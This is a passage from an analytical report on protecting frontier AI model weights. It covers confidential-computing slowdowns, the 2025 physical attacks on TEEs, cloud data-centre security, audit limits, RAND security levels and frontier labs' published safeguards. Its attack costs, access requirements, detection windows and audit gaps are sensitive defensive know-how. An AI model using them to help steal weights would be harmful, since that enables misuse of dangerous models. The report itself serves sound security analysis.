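Published measurements of the slowdown range from about 1% to 40%. The figures below are all for NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, the generation after the H100, and all come from companies with a commercial interest in confidential computing. NVIDIA measured its own product. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) comes from Confidential.ai, and *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) comes from Phala.

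| Measured by | Accelerator | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA (vendor's figures) | B300 | 1.0% to 7.5% when serving a model |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1% to 3% when serving with well-configured software; 30% to 40% with standard software; 10% to 13% in training |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | 13% to 27% when serving a model |

The results differ so much mainly because of software. The accelerator itself calculates at almost full speed. Yin and Wang measured 99.8% of normal performance on matrix multiplication, the main operation in a language model. The delay comes from communication with the CPU. In their test, transfers to the accelerator fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes a second when one program context handled them.

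Confidential mode also slows work that is sent to the accelerator in many small pieces. Asad and Grunseid found that it adds about 12 microseconds to each piece of work the CPU submits. In a simulated model that needed 181 submissions per step, this made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the submissions into one reduced the slowdown to 4%. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting, although most of their headline figures come from single runs.

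The penalty also depends on the workload. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that on an H200, a late model of the H100 generation, it falls as the server handles more requests together and as inputs get longer. Starting a server can take much longer unless the lab adapts its software. Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one they designed for confidential mode.

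A frontier lab has engineers who can make such changes, so it seems able to keep the loss to a few per cent when serving a model on one machine. The loss is larger in training because the accelerators must encrypt the data they constantly exchange. Asad and Grunseid used a single server with eight accelerators and did not measure traffic between servers, so their figure of 10% to 13% may not hold for a frontier training run across thousands of machines.

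Using several accelerators also leaves a gap in what the lab can verify. On the B300 system that Yin and Wang tested, software on the host controls the switches that connect the accelerators. The lab can verify the processor and the accelerators but can't yet verify that software or the routes it has set up, so it has to trust the provider for both.

### Physical attacks from 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the processor side of confidential computing. All three require attaching a small device between a server's memory and its motherboard.

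| Attack | Access needed | Approximate cost | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory | $50 | Data protected by Intel's SGX, an older system than TDX; a way round attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | Physical access to a server with DDR4 memory, and control of its system software | Under $1,000 | The key that an SGX server uses to sign attestations |
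| TEE.fail | Physical access to a server with DDR5 memory, and control of its operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Secret keys on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems, in some cases including attestation keys |

TEE.fail matters most for current AI servers because they use the newer DDR5 memory. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia, AMD* reports that the attack takes three minutes. The researchers used the compromised processor to make an AI workload appear protected when it was not, without breaking into NVIDIA's accelerator.

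Stealing an attestation key can do more damage than reading one server's memory. An attacker with the key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and the broker may then send the data key to that machine. The attacker could extract the attestation key from a server they own, without ever entering the lab's data centre. To counter this, the broker can check that the hardware is genuine and also accept only specific machines that the lab knows are in the right building.

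Intel, AMD and NVIDIA replied that they don't promise their products will stop physical attacks. This is defensible when guards control access to the servers, but less helpful to a lab that adopted confidential computing because it didn't want to trust the provider's staff, some of whom handle the servers as part of their job. The boundary is also less clear than the companies suggest, because according to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's threat model includes attackers who monitor the connection between processor and accelerator but excludes more sophisticated physical attacks.

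These attacks do little to help the opportunists that SL2 is meant to stop, who usually work remotely. But the attacks use equipment that costs less than many laptops, and they show that confidential computing does not yet meet RAND's SL4 condition on physical attacks.

### Weights in the accelerator's own memory

In *CloakLM*, Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) argue that weights remain exposed even when confidential computing works as designed. They say that the accelerator restricts access to its memory but does not encrypt the contents, so someone who probed the hardware could recover readable weights.

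Independent work by Gu and colleagues supports the claim about encryption for the H100, stating that code and data must be in plaintext in the accelerator's memory while it runs. For Blackwell, the sources conflict. Yin and Wang say that access controls, rather than encryption, protect the memory, but they cite Gu and colleagues, whose experiments were on the H100. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100, an early Blackwell model, introduced memory encryption, but it did not test one. Asad and Grunseid also describe the weights as encrypted in the accelerator's memory, but did not audit this.

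Physically reading the accelerator's memory is much harder than attaching a device to a server's memory slot, because the memory is inside the same package as the processor chip. An attacker would have to open the package and probe dense internal wiring, which Gu and colleagues consider technically challenging and likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues did not attempt it. They tested their defence on L40S accelerators, which have no confidential mode, and emulated intercepting traffic because they lacked the special hardware. So their experiments don't demonstrate the exposure they describe, though it is plausible, at least on the H100.

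Their proposed defence scatters the weights around the accelerator's memory and regularly rearranges them, which makes a raw copy hard to reassemble. They reconstructed up to 11 GB of a model from a memory dump in about eight hours without the defence, but could not reconstruct even 64 MB in the same time with it. The software had no measurable effect on the model's speed, apart from a pause of about 1.5 to 3 seconds for each rearrangement.

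However, CloakLM assumes that the host's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy. An administrator with root on the serving machine can locate the pieces of the model and put them back in order. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

A more lasting solution may need new hardware. RAND recommends developing devices that resemble a hardware security module but can run a model, so that the weights never leave them in readable form. In *AI Security Priorities*, experts ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security, and wider use of confidential computing fourth.

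## Physical protections at cloud data centres

The cheapest attacks on confidential computing require someone to attach a device inside a server. Simpler thefts, such as pulling a drive out of a rack, also require physical access. A lab that rents from a large cloud provider relies on the provider to keep attackers out. RAND accepts these providers' sites as meeting SL2's guarding requirement.

AWS and Google publish descriptions of their data centres. These are the companies' own accounts and contain few figures, so they are better evidence of how a site is designed than of how well its guards perform.

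### From the fence to the server room

According to AWS's *Data Center Controls*, employees who need to enter a site must apply for access, giving a business reason, the part of the building they need and how long they need it. Their permission ends when that time runs out. An approved AWS employee must apply on behalf of any outsider. At Google, one per cent of staff get to visit a data centre, according to a post on the company's blog by an employee who toured one.

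Google's *Protecting the world's data with industry-leading security* describes six layers of physical security at the company's sites. The outermost is a fence with signs that marks the property boundary. The second layer has an anti-climb fence, a vehicle crash barrier, overlapping thermal cameras and guards who patrol day and night.

AWS puts security officers at its entry gates, and supervisors watch officers and visitors by camera. But according to AWS's *Perimeter Layer*, features such as fencing and intrusion detection vary by location, so a lab can't assume every AWS site has the same perimeter. An AWS vice-president told a conference in 2015 that three physical barriers surrounded its data centres (Fortune, 2015).

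The next checks are at the building, where Google uses several checkpoints, ID badges and iris scans. AWS staff must pass two-factor authentication at least twice before they reach the data centre floor, according to AWS's *Nitro System security in context*. Visitors show identification, sign in and are escorted throughout. An escort can keep visitors away from racks they have no reason to touch, but may not recognise tampering disguised as a repair on the rack they came to service.

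A thief may also try to follow an employee through an open door. At AWS, each person has to authenticate to enter a server room and badge again to leave. If someone forces a door, holds it open or goes through without authenticating, an alarm sounds and alerts a 24-hour security operations centre. A stricter design is the mantrap, a small room with two doors that are never open at the same time, which makes it much harder for two people to enter on one badge.

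Microsoft focuses more on what people carry in its description of its Azure sites. Everyone passes through a full-body metal detector when entering and leaving the data centre floor, and only approved devices are allowed in. Microsoft also has cameras on the front and back of every server rack, while AWS specifies cameras at the entrances to server rooms. Rack cameras are more useful after an incident because they show what people touched, not just who was in the room.

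### Protection at the rack

Someone who has passed all these checks can physically reach the servers. In many company data centres, the racks are open and the machines have exposed ports, so anyone on the floor could plug in a USB stick carrying malicious software. Google says it plans for attackers who already have legitimate access to the floor.

Google first removes or disables exposed ports and restricts the rest in firmware. In some cases it also encloses racks behind locked doors with alarms. Software on the machines, including on their baseboard management controllers, reports login attempts, newly inserted devices and signs of tampering. If the reports suggest an attack, for example when a rack door alarm coincides with an opened server case, the affected programs can wipe their sensitive data, the network can cut off the rack, and the work can move to other machines.

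Google's conclusion that an attacker who reaches a machine this way can't extract any data is too strong as a general claim, because the response depends on the sensors detecting the attack and the system classifying it correctly. Hardware in the largest AI clusters fails every day, so technicians often have good reasons to open a server. Wiping the machine each time would disrupt training, but making an exception for every repair order would miss a dishonest technician.

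AWS's *Data Layer* says that AWS servers can warn staff of attempts to remove data, and that a server is disabled automatically if a breach occurs. A lab that wants to rely on either company's system should ask which accelerator servers have it, since both descriptions cover the provider's data centres in general.

### How drives leave the building

Large data centres replace drives constantly, and any discarded drive may hold part of a checkpoint. RAND describes waste disposal as an easy, low-risk opportunity for attackers and cites companies that threw out drives without destroying the data on them.

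AWS treats every drive that has held customer data as critical equipment from installation to destruction. It keeps each drive under its control until it has decommissioned the drive using techniques from NIST 800-88, the US government's guidelines for erasing storage media. The guidelines describe three degrees of erasure. Clearing overwrites the data with ordinary commands. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in a laboratory, and can be done on a self-encrypting drive by destroying the key inside it. Destruction means shredding, melting or burning the drive so that nobody can use it again.

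Google wipes each encrypted drive in several steps, with two independent checks, before the drive leaves its custody. If a drive fails this process, Google shreds it on site. The shredding room has its own access list, and staff pass drives into it through a two-way locker, so only the people who work there can reach the drives waiting for destruction. According to the hardware review site ServeTheHome, people leaving a Google data centre also go through metal detectors, which makes it harder to carry a drive out.

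These procedures protect against mistakes as well as theft. Encryption should keep a drive's contents unreadable if a worker puts it in the wrong bin, and shredding destroys any unencrypted checkpoint that a lab's software has left on the drive.

### How physical protection and encryption cover each other

Encryption and physical security stop different kinds of theft, and each makes up for some failures of the other. The table covers a lab that encrypts its stored weights but does not use confidential computing.

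| Event | What the building contributes | What encryption contributes | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen drive | Locked rooms, exit checks and an inventory of drives | Makes the contents unreadable without the key | Any readable copy that software left on the drive |
| Stolen server, switched off | The same, and the server is bulky and hard to hide | Protects its disks; the weights in memory fade once the power is off | Readable files and passwords on unencrypted disks |
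| Access to a running server | Escorts, cameras, locked racks and tamper alarms | Very little, because the server has already decrypted the weights | The weights and possibly the data key in memory |
| Planted device | Closed ports, checks on what people carry in, and searches | Protects data that the device sees only in encrypted form | Typed passwords, unencrypted traffic or memory, depending on where the device sits |
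| Bribed technician | Limited access, logs and supervision | Protects the drives the technician handles | Running servers that the technician has permission to open |

A single drive from a provider's storage service is less useful to a thief than the disk inside a server that runs the model. Google, for example, splits stored data into chunks with random names and spreads them over many machines, so one storage drive is likely to hold only fragments of a large checkpoint. The server's disk may hold a complete, readable copy cached by the serving software.

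A server's memory chips keep their contents briefly after the server is switched off. RAND lists an attack in which someone freezes the chips with liquid nitrogen to preserve the contents long enough to read out encryption keys. This requires preparation and time alone with the machine, so the threat comes mainly from intruders who have already got past the building's security.

RAND also warns that encryption alone can't keep out an attacker who has physical access. The attacker can install a device or a program and wait for an authorised person to unlock the data. In one of its examples, attackers who hoped to steal hundreds of millions of pounds posed as night cleaners and installed keystroke recorders on computers at the London office of the Japanese bank Sumitomo Mitsui.

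Providers sometimes rely on physical security instead of encryption. Google encrypts traffic between the programs on its cloud infrastructure, but allows exceptions for some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays inside the data centre's physical perimeter. Google does not name these workloads, but training a large model would be an obvious candidate because encryption slows it down. Where an exception applies, someone who tapped a cable inside the building could read the traffic.

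A bribed technician is the hardest attacker to guard against, because most of these measures keep out people who lack permission, which the technician has. Time limits and logs reduce what the technician can do unnoticed, and having a second person present who understands the repair can reduce it further.

### Documented break-ins and attacks

RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches, almost 12% of which involved some physical element. The database may define "physical" more broadly than RAND does, and it includes lost laptops and office burglaries as well as breaches at data centres.

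In the best-known data centre robbery, in Chicago in 2007, attackers incapacitated a guard and took thousands of dollars' worth of server equipment. It was the fourth break-in at the site in two years. The hosting company, C I Host, told its customers that the robbers had cut through a reinforced wall with a power saw. Card readers and cameras are of limited use if robbers can break through a wall, or if nobody arrives in time to stop them.

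The Chicago robbers took equipment, and nothing in RAND's account suggests that they wanted particular data. Such thieves have a stronger motive to steal today's AI servers, because one machine with eight accelerators can cost several hundred thousand dollars. A gang could steal one for the hardware and unintentionally take a lab's cached weights with it. Encrypting the disks would prevent the thieves from reading the weights.

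Governments can also take control of a site. RAND reports that on the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. Soldiers who control a building can force its staff to open doors and log in, so separating the encryption keys from the storage helps only if the people who control the keys are somewhere else.

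Attacks that damage data centres are a different problem from theft. In March 2026 AWS said that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain. AWS described structural damage, disrupted power and water damage from fire suppression, but did not report any theft of data. A lab with copies of its checkpoints and keys in another region would lose computing capacity in such an attack but keep its model. Encryption still matters, because a damaged building may have lost its fence, locks and guards while the drives inside are intact.

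Attackers can also exploit a site's own security systems. RAND cites hackers who gained access to about 150,000 Verkada security cameras. The hackers did not use this access for a burglary, but RAND notes that a burglar could have used it to study blind spots or switch cameras off during a break-in. The network that runs a data centre's doors and cameras therefore needs to be secured as carefully as its servers.

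### What SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits check

Most customers can't send their own inspectors through a cloud provider's buildings, so they rely on outside auditors. AWS says auditors check it against more than 2,600 requirements over the year. Depending on the audit, the auditors may watch entrances and corridors, review camera footage, test door controls, and ask employees how they dispose of drives.

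A SOC 2 report gives an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The criteria include limiting physical access to data centres and removing data from equipment before disposal. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often 6 to 12 months, and is much more useful to a lab. For example, the auditor may sample that period's access requests and check that someone approved each one.

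ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including 14 physical ones that cover areas such as perimeters, entry, monitoring, cabling, maintenance and equipment disposal. The company decides which controls apply and has to justify any it leaves out. A certificate normally lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

A SOC 2 report gives customers much more detail than an ISO certificate. The certificate briefly states what the certification covers, and providers usually publish it. A full SOC 2 report describes the controls, the auditor's tests and any failures, and providers normally share it only under a confidentiality agreement. AWS customers can download the company's report from a portal called AWS Artifact. A lab should check that the report covers the sites that hold its weights and read the list of failures,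 since a company can receive a SOC 2 report even if some controls failed the auditor's tests.

Neither audit requires anyone to attempt a break-in. The auditors can establish that a door is locked and its log is complete, but they don't have to test whether a trained team could talk its way past the guards or whether a technician would accept a bribe. They also work from samples and may not visit every building. Even with these limits, the audits are reasonable evidence for SL2, which concerns opportunistic attackers. For SL3, RAND asks for physical penetration tests, in which a hired team tries to get in.

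### Leased buildings, GPU clouds and single-lab campuses

RAND's assumption about "standard cloud providers" works best when one company owns the building, guards it and runs the servers. Many data centres have more complicated arrangements. Even Google, which designs and builds its own data centres, puts some servers in buildings that other companies run. In those buildings, Google adds its own biometric checks, cameras and metal detectors to the landlord's security, and says it follows the same regulatory standards as at its own sites. RAND's assumption seems reasonable for Google's leased space, provided these measures work as described.

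Strong physical protection is less certain at newer companies that specialise in renting out AI accelerators, often called GPU clouds. CoreWeave, one of the largest, grew mainly by leasing space from data centre owners. A GPU cloud may protect leased space as well as Google protects its data centres, but being a cloud provider doesn't guarantee it. The wording of RAND's 2024 shortcut doesn't specify which of these companies count as standard.

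Large campuses built for one lab divide the work further. When the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, began operating in 2025, Crusoe was the developer, Oracle rented the site and ran the cloud service, and OpenAI used the computing power. In an arrangement like this, one company may employ the gate guards, another may control the doors to the server rooms, and a third may send people to repair the cooling. Any of them could assume that another company is checking the contractors.

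When a cloud company rents a data centre, SOC 2 allows it to leave the landlord's controls out of its own audit report, which auditors call the carve-out method. The report then lists what the company expects the landlord to do, but the audit doesn't test whether the landlord does it. If the landlord controls the fence and the front door, the AI lab needs the landlord's report as well.

A campus for a single lab also has security advantages, because no other customer's staff have a reason to be there and the lab can influence the design before construction starts. However, the campus's location and purpose are usually well known, and builders may still be working on one part while another is running models.

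A lab can change more if it raises these questions early. *Data Center Security Principles* (2026), from the Security Industry Association, an American trade body, calls for security staff to be involved before a company buys land or signs a lease. They should consider the neighbours, the jurisdiction and whether the site can meet physical standards without excessively expensive additions. A lab that discovers a shared loading bay or a thin wall after signing the lease may have to pay for guards to compensate.

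Operators also need to consider supply chain security before a data centre opens. IAPS warns that attackers could tamper with cables, cooling or power equipment before anyone installs it. Guards and badge readers won't catch this, because the equipment arrives in an approved delivery and an approved worker installs it.

A lab using one of the three largest clouds can meet the physical part of the baseline mostly by obtaining the right audit report. A lab whose servers are in any other kind of building should find out who is responsible for each barrier between the street and those servers, and have the contract state this.

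### What SL3 adds

SL3 is meant to stop organised criminals and insiders, so its physical rules are more specific. Every route from a public space to the machines must pass through at least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints at all times. The main entrances AWS and Google describe would probably satisfy this, but the rule also applies to loading bays, emergency exits and maintenance routes, which a lab would have to check on a floor plan.

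RAND wants the lab or a high-end professional security service to protect the site, "as opposed to" the building's owner. Read literally, this could rule out an AWS building that AWS guards. RAND probably had ordinary commercial landlords in mind. The rule makes sense for them because a landlord's guards work for all of its tenants and may know little about what any one tenant has to protect.

Staff must also search the premises for intruders frequently, for example every hour. Google patrols the outside of its buildings, but these patrols could miss an intruder already hiding among the racks. RAND suggests searching for unauthorised devices once a month.

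If someone plants a device at a random time between monthly searches, it will stay in place for about 15 days on average before the next search. Over a mobile connection of 10 megabits per second, it could send about 1.6 terabytes in that time, enough for a complete copy of some frontier models. The device would first need access to unencrypted weights, and the building might block its signal. Still, monthly searches work better as a backup to closed ports and tamper alarms than as the main defence.

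SL3's rule on shared machines would change a typical cloud set-up the most. Devices that store weights, or information critical to the weights' security such as encryption keys, must not be shared with other organisations. Labs often rent whole accelerator servers, so the machines that run the model can meet the rule fairly easily. The rule is harder to meet for storage. Google says that it normally spreads customers' data across shared infrastructure, with exceptions such as servers that a customer rents exclusively. A standard object storage service would therefore break the rule, as would a standard key management system whose hardware security modules (HSMs) serve many customers. A lab aiming for SL3 would need dedicated storage and a dedicated HSM cluster, which require extra maintenance.

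RAND also asks for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data and gives AWS GovCloud as an example. Only employees whose US citizenship AWS has confirmed can physically enter GovCloud's data centres. This reduces the number of people who can enter, though citizenship is a weak test of whether someone would take a bribe.

RAND appears to be developing SL3 beyond its 2024 list. NIST's *AIDC Security Workshop Agenda* (2026) includes a RAND talk called "RAND SL3 Standard", in the same session as a presentation on protecting AI data centres from states.

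### Designs meant to withstand states

That presentation came from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out the group's preliminary draft. They assume an attack by the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion, and want labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

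The draft's construction rules come from ICD 705, the US standard for rooms that hold highly classified intelligence. Every entrance has a mantrap. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter the protected areas without an escort, and they must work in pairs. The network has no connection to the outside world. Within it, the systems that handle weights form separate enclaves, each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how much data can leave.

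The racks for these systems also need shielding against electromagnetic emissions, which can reveal what a computer is processing. The weights are too large to leak easily this way, but a data key is only 32 bytes. RAND cites researchers who used $3,000 worth of equipment to extract a decryption key from outside the room. IAPS judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against such attacks, and says the hardware is difficult for outsiders to study because its designs are secret.

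Anything above an enclave's data limit has to travel between buildings on encrypted physical media, so a lab might have to use couriers to synchronise a training run across sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may make multi-site training impossible. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes facilities that only run finished models. Each is divided into strictly separated parts with data diodes between them, which are hardware links that carry data in only one direction. An attacker who gets a malicious request in through a diode can't use the same link to bring the weights out. The protocols between the parts also come with mathematical proofs that they behave as specified.

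In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unachievable, but it now says companies could build these SL5 facilities with proven technology. The facilities' narrower purpose explains much of the change. A building that runs a fixed model on fixed software, with few connections and very few people inside, gives attackers far fewer ways in than one where researchers train new models every day.

These restrictions make the design unsuitable for most commercial services. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and suggests starting with detailed designs and prototypes. A lab could keep its most dangerous model in such a building and serve its other models from ordinary data centres, but it would still have to train the dangerous model somewhere and protect the weights while moving them to the building.

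## What frontier labs disclose and what standards and laws require

Labs seldom say which building holds a particular model, but their announcements about computing power show whose machines run their models. Unless those machines use confidential computing, they hold the weights in readable form.

### Whose data centres hold the weights

Anthropic rents computing from the three largest cloud providers. In October 2025 Amazon, its main training partner, opened Project Rainier, a cluster with nearly 500,000 of Amazon's own AI chips, for Anthropic's use. The same month Anthropic said it would use up to a million of Google's chips. In November it committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft and announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, a GPU cloud company.

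Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025. OpenAI has since also turned to Oracle, CoreWeave and Google, and in November 2025 it signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon.

Google, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) mostly run their own sites. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips in its own data centres. Meta builds large campuses, though it also rents capacity from CoreWeave. xAI built its Colossus cluster in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee.

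RAND lets a lab count a standard cloud provider's guards towards SL2. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore count the guards at Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's own buildings for the computing they rent there, and Google can count its guards for its own models. Meta and xAI have to provide the guards and locks at their own sites or check that a contractor does, and Anthropic will have to do the same as its own sites open.

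Each additional provider also adds work, because it has its own operators, key management system and audit reports. A lab that sets a strict key policy at one provider has to recreate it at every other one.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives one of the most detailed public accounts of how a lab protects its weights. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it applies to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, having not established that the model could give such help but no longer able to rule it out.

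The ASL numbers are Anthropic's own and don't correspond to RAND's levels. The security half of ASL-3 is supposed to make Anthropic "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard says which attackers it means:

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Politically motivated hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can develop new kinds of attack |
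| Corporate espionage teams | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| State-sponsored groups using broad, untargeted techniques | |
| Employees without access to systems that process weights | Employees who have such access or can request it |

Apart from the employees, the covered attackers are close to those RAND assigns to SL3.

Anthropic says it added more than 100 controls for ASL-3. Anyone who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This process is similar to what RAND asks for at SL3.

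Anthropic's company computers run only approved software. In the code repositories that hold weights and security systems, some changes need additional reviews, and every change must carry a cryptographic signature. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This saves time, but Claude is a weak second reviewer for code it wrote. Anthropic says Claude supplements its human reviewers rather than replacing them.

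#### Encryption and buildings

In its account, Anthropic says very little about weight encryption and physical security, the two main measures in the baseline. It lists encryption among its network security measures but doesn't give the cipher, the key length or the location of the keys. An outsider therefore can't confirm from the account that Anthropic meets SL2's requirements. Anthropic probably meets the one on key length, since the large cloud providers encrypt stored objects with 256-bit AES by default. Access to the keys matters more than their length, but Anthropic doesn't say who can use them.

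The physical measures it describes are mostly for offices. They include layered office security, rules for guests and secure destruction of storage media. The physical attacks it considered were also mainly on offices, where an intruder might steal a laptop or plant a listening device, and on employees, who might be coerced.

Anthropic largely leaves data centre security to its partners, which must implement "equivalent security controls". Anthropic's list of these controls covers logins, code review, logging, separation of systems, insider threats and penetration testing, but not guards, locks or the disposal of drives. The omission may not matter much at Amazon or Google, whose own standards cover all three, but it would matter at a new site run by a less experienced company.

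Anthropic had published a more specific plan in October 2024, a non-binding list of intended ASL-3 measures on a page that it still updates (Anthropic, 2026). It planned to sweep its premises regularly for intruders, search for surveillance devices and hire teams to attempt break-ins. It also planned to plant fake model weights as bait to reveal intruders, and to give researchers tools that did not need direct access to the weights. The 2025 account confirms that Anthropic uses bait of some kind but doesn't list the sweeps among its physical measures, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic carried out that part of the plan.

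#### What outsiders have checked

Anthropic is the source for all of this. Outside auditors have certified the company under standards including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Other outside reviewers examined an early design of the ASL-3 controls, and Anthropic says they suggested important improvements, but it did not publish their findings.

The company also discloses some weaknesses. It says it still had to reduce the number of exceptions and bypasses to its controls. An attacker may look for exceptions to the rules on weight access. The company also expected ASL-3 to require 5% to 10% of its employees to work on security, and when it activated the standard, 5.2% did, including those in related roles.

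### The insiders ASL-3 leaves out

Anthropic changed its definition of an insider on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3. Until then the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state.

The term "sophisticated insider" is misleading because it is defined by access, not skill. It includes anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who occasionally asks for an hour on such a system qualifies even if they know nothing about espionage. Someone who has never had access is a "basic" insider, and ASL-3 covers them.

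The exclusion therefore applies to most of the administrators who can get past storage encryption. Anthropic restricts these employees by requiring two people to approve access and by limiting outgoing data, but it doesn't claim that the restrictions would stop them. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop disgruntled employees as well as criminals, so Anthropic claims less protection against employees than SL3 is meant to provide.

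There is a reasonable case for the narrower claim. An engineer who repairs the software that loads the weights needs considerable control over it, and RAND's SL2 doesn't cover insiders either. A lab that admits it can't reliably stop such an engineer informs the public better than one that promises to stop everybody. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it.

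The definition also leaves the status of some outside workers unclear. A cloud provider's technician may be able to open a server that runs Claude even without a login. Whether that counts as access to a system that processes weights depends on how Anthropic interprets the definition. That interpretation also determines whether Anthropic is claiming that ASL-3 stops a bribed technician.

### What Anthropic kept in 2026

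Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The new version commits the company to maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections. It no longer lists specific controls for more capable models, because Anthropic found such lists too rigid. Instead, it describes the argument a developer should be able to make about the remaining risk.

Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It recommends that developers apply security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" to any model that could help a moderately resourced team backed by experts create weapons far more destructive than past pandemics. For such a model, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against more kinds of misuse. It says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

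Anthropic argues that a careful lab that pauses to improve its security may let less careful labs set the pace. The argument has some force for weight theft, since a thief who wants a dangerous model can target whichever lab protects an equivalent one least. It doesn't apply to a lab whose model is clearly ahead, because a thief can't get the same capability elsewhere. Anthropic's policy covers this case by committing the company, if it has clear evidence that it leads in highly capable models, to delay development and deployment as needed to make a strong argument that it has contained the risk.

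Three smaller updates followed in April and May 2026. Anthropic says they mostly clarified thresholds and gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, more power over outside reviews.

Under Anthropic's new policy, another organisation checks roughly once a year whether the company followed the policy's procedures, but not whether its security works. Anthropic must also publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. An outside reviewer must assess the report if it covers highly capable models and Anthropic has withheld significant information from the public version. The reviewer judges whether the report's reasoning is sound, but does not test security by trying to steal the weights.

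#### Plans for its own buildings

Anthropic (2026) keeps its security goals in a separate, non-binding Frontier Safety Roadmap. On 19 October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres and for platform security, saying that both matter more as it builds its own data centres and rents more bare servers. It aims to complete a "strong majority" of a longer list of security improvements by July 2027. It redacts parts of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers.

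Anthropic has also built prototypes of its main systems to test how they would work without an outside network connection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it was planning to start running some finished models in isolated environments in the near future. Anthropic used the prototypes mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it put off the matching physical controls in favour of other work.

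A second project checks that a model's answers come from a specific set of weights. It helps detect tampering but wouldn't reveal that someone had copied the weights and was running them elsewhere.

A recent failure gives some evidence about detection. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at data-labelling contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them send requests to Anthropic's models. They could use Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but only found out through an outside tip in April 2026, after the route had been open for weeks. The contractors took no weights and didn't need them to use the model, which ran on Anthropic's own servers.

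### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

In June 2024, OpenAI said that staff needed approval from several people to access stored research weights, that the storage connected privately to its own network and not to the open internet, and that outgoing traffic from its research systems could go only to approved destinations. It kept passwords and other secrets in a key management service. In 2025, while preparing for models with greater biological capabilities, OpenAI listed a similar combination of access limits, outgoing traffic controls and monitoring, and mentioned a programme for detecting insider risks.

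In May 2024 OpenAI also set out a research agenda calling for accelerators that keep weights encrypted until they reach the chip, and for stronger physical security at data centres. The agenda didn't describe OpenAI's own systems. Auditors have examined the company's business products under SOC 2, but such an audit doesn't establish how it protects the weights of an unreleased model.

Google's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 uses RAND's scale to recommend security levels for models. It recommends SL2 for models that could significantly help people carry out mass-casualty attacks or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. These recommendations are for the whole industry and don't show which level Google has achieved.

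Google thus considers the baseline enough for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic takes a similar position in its recommendation to the industry, which is to take precautions against "opportunistic theft" of such models. Its own ASL-3 standard is more demanding and covers organised criminals and corporate spies. The two companies may disagree about who would try to steal such a model, or Google may expect the people who want help with a weapon to be poor hackers.

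Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives much less detail. For its most dangerous category of model, Meta would restrict access to a small number of experts and add protections against hacking and theft, as far as these are technically feasible and commercially practicable. The framework doesn't specify which attackers the protections should stop. At the time, Meta published the weights of many of its models, after which protecting those weights from theft served no purpose.

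xAI made a much bigger claim in August 2025. It said its information security was sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical information about its models. That would include criminal syndicates, and so would put xAI at about SL3 against outsiders. Its framework doesn't describe the controls in enough detail for a reader to judge the claim, and it cites no independent test.

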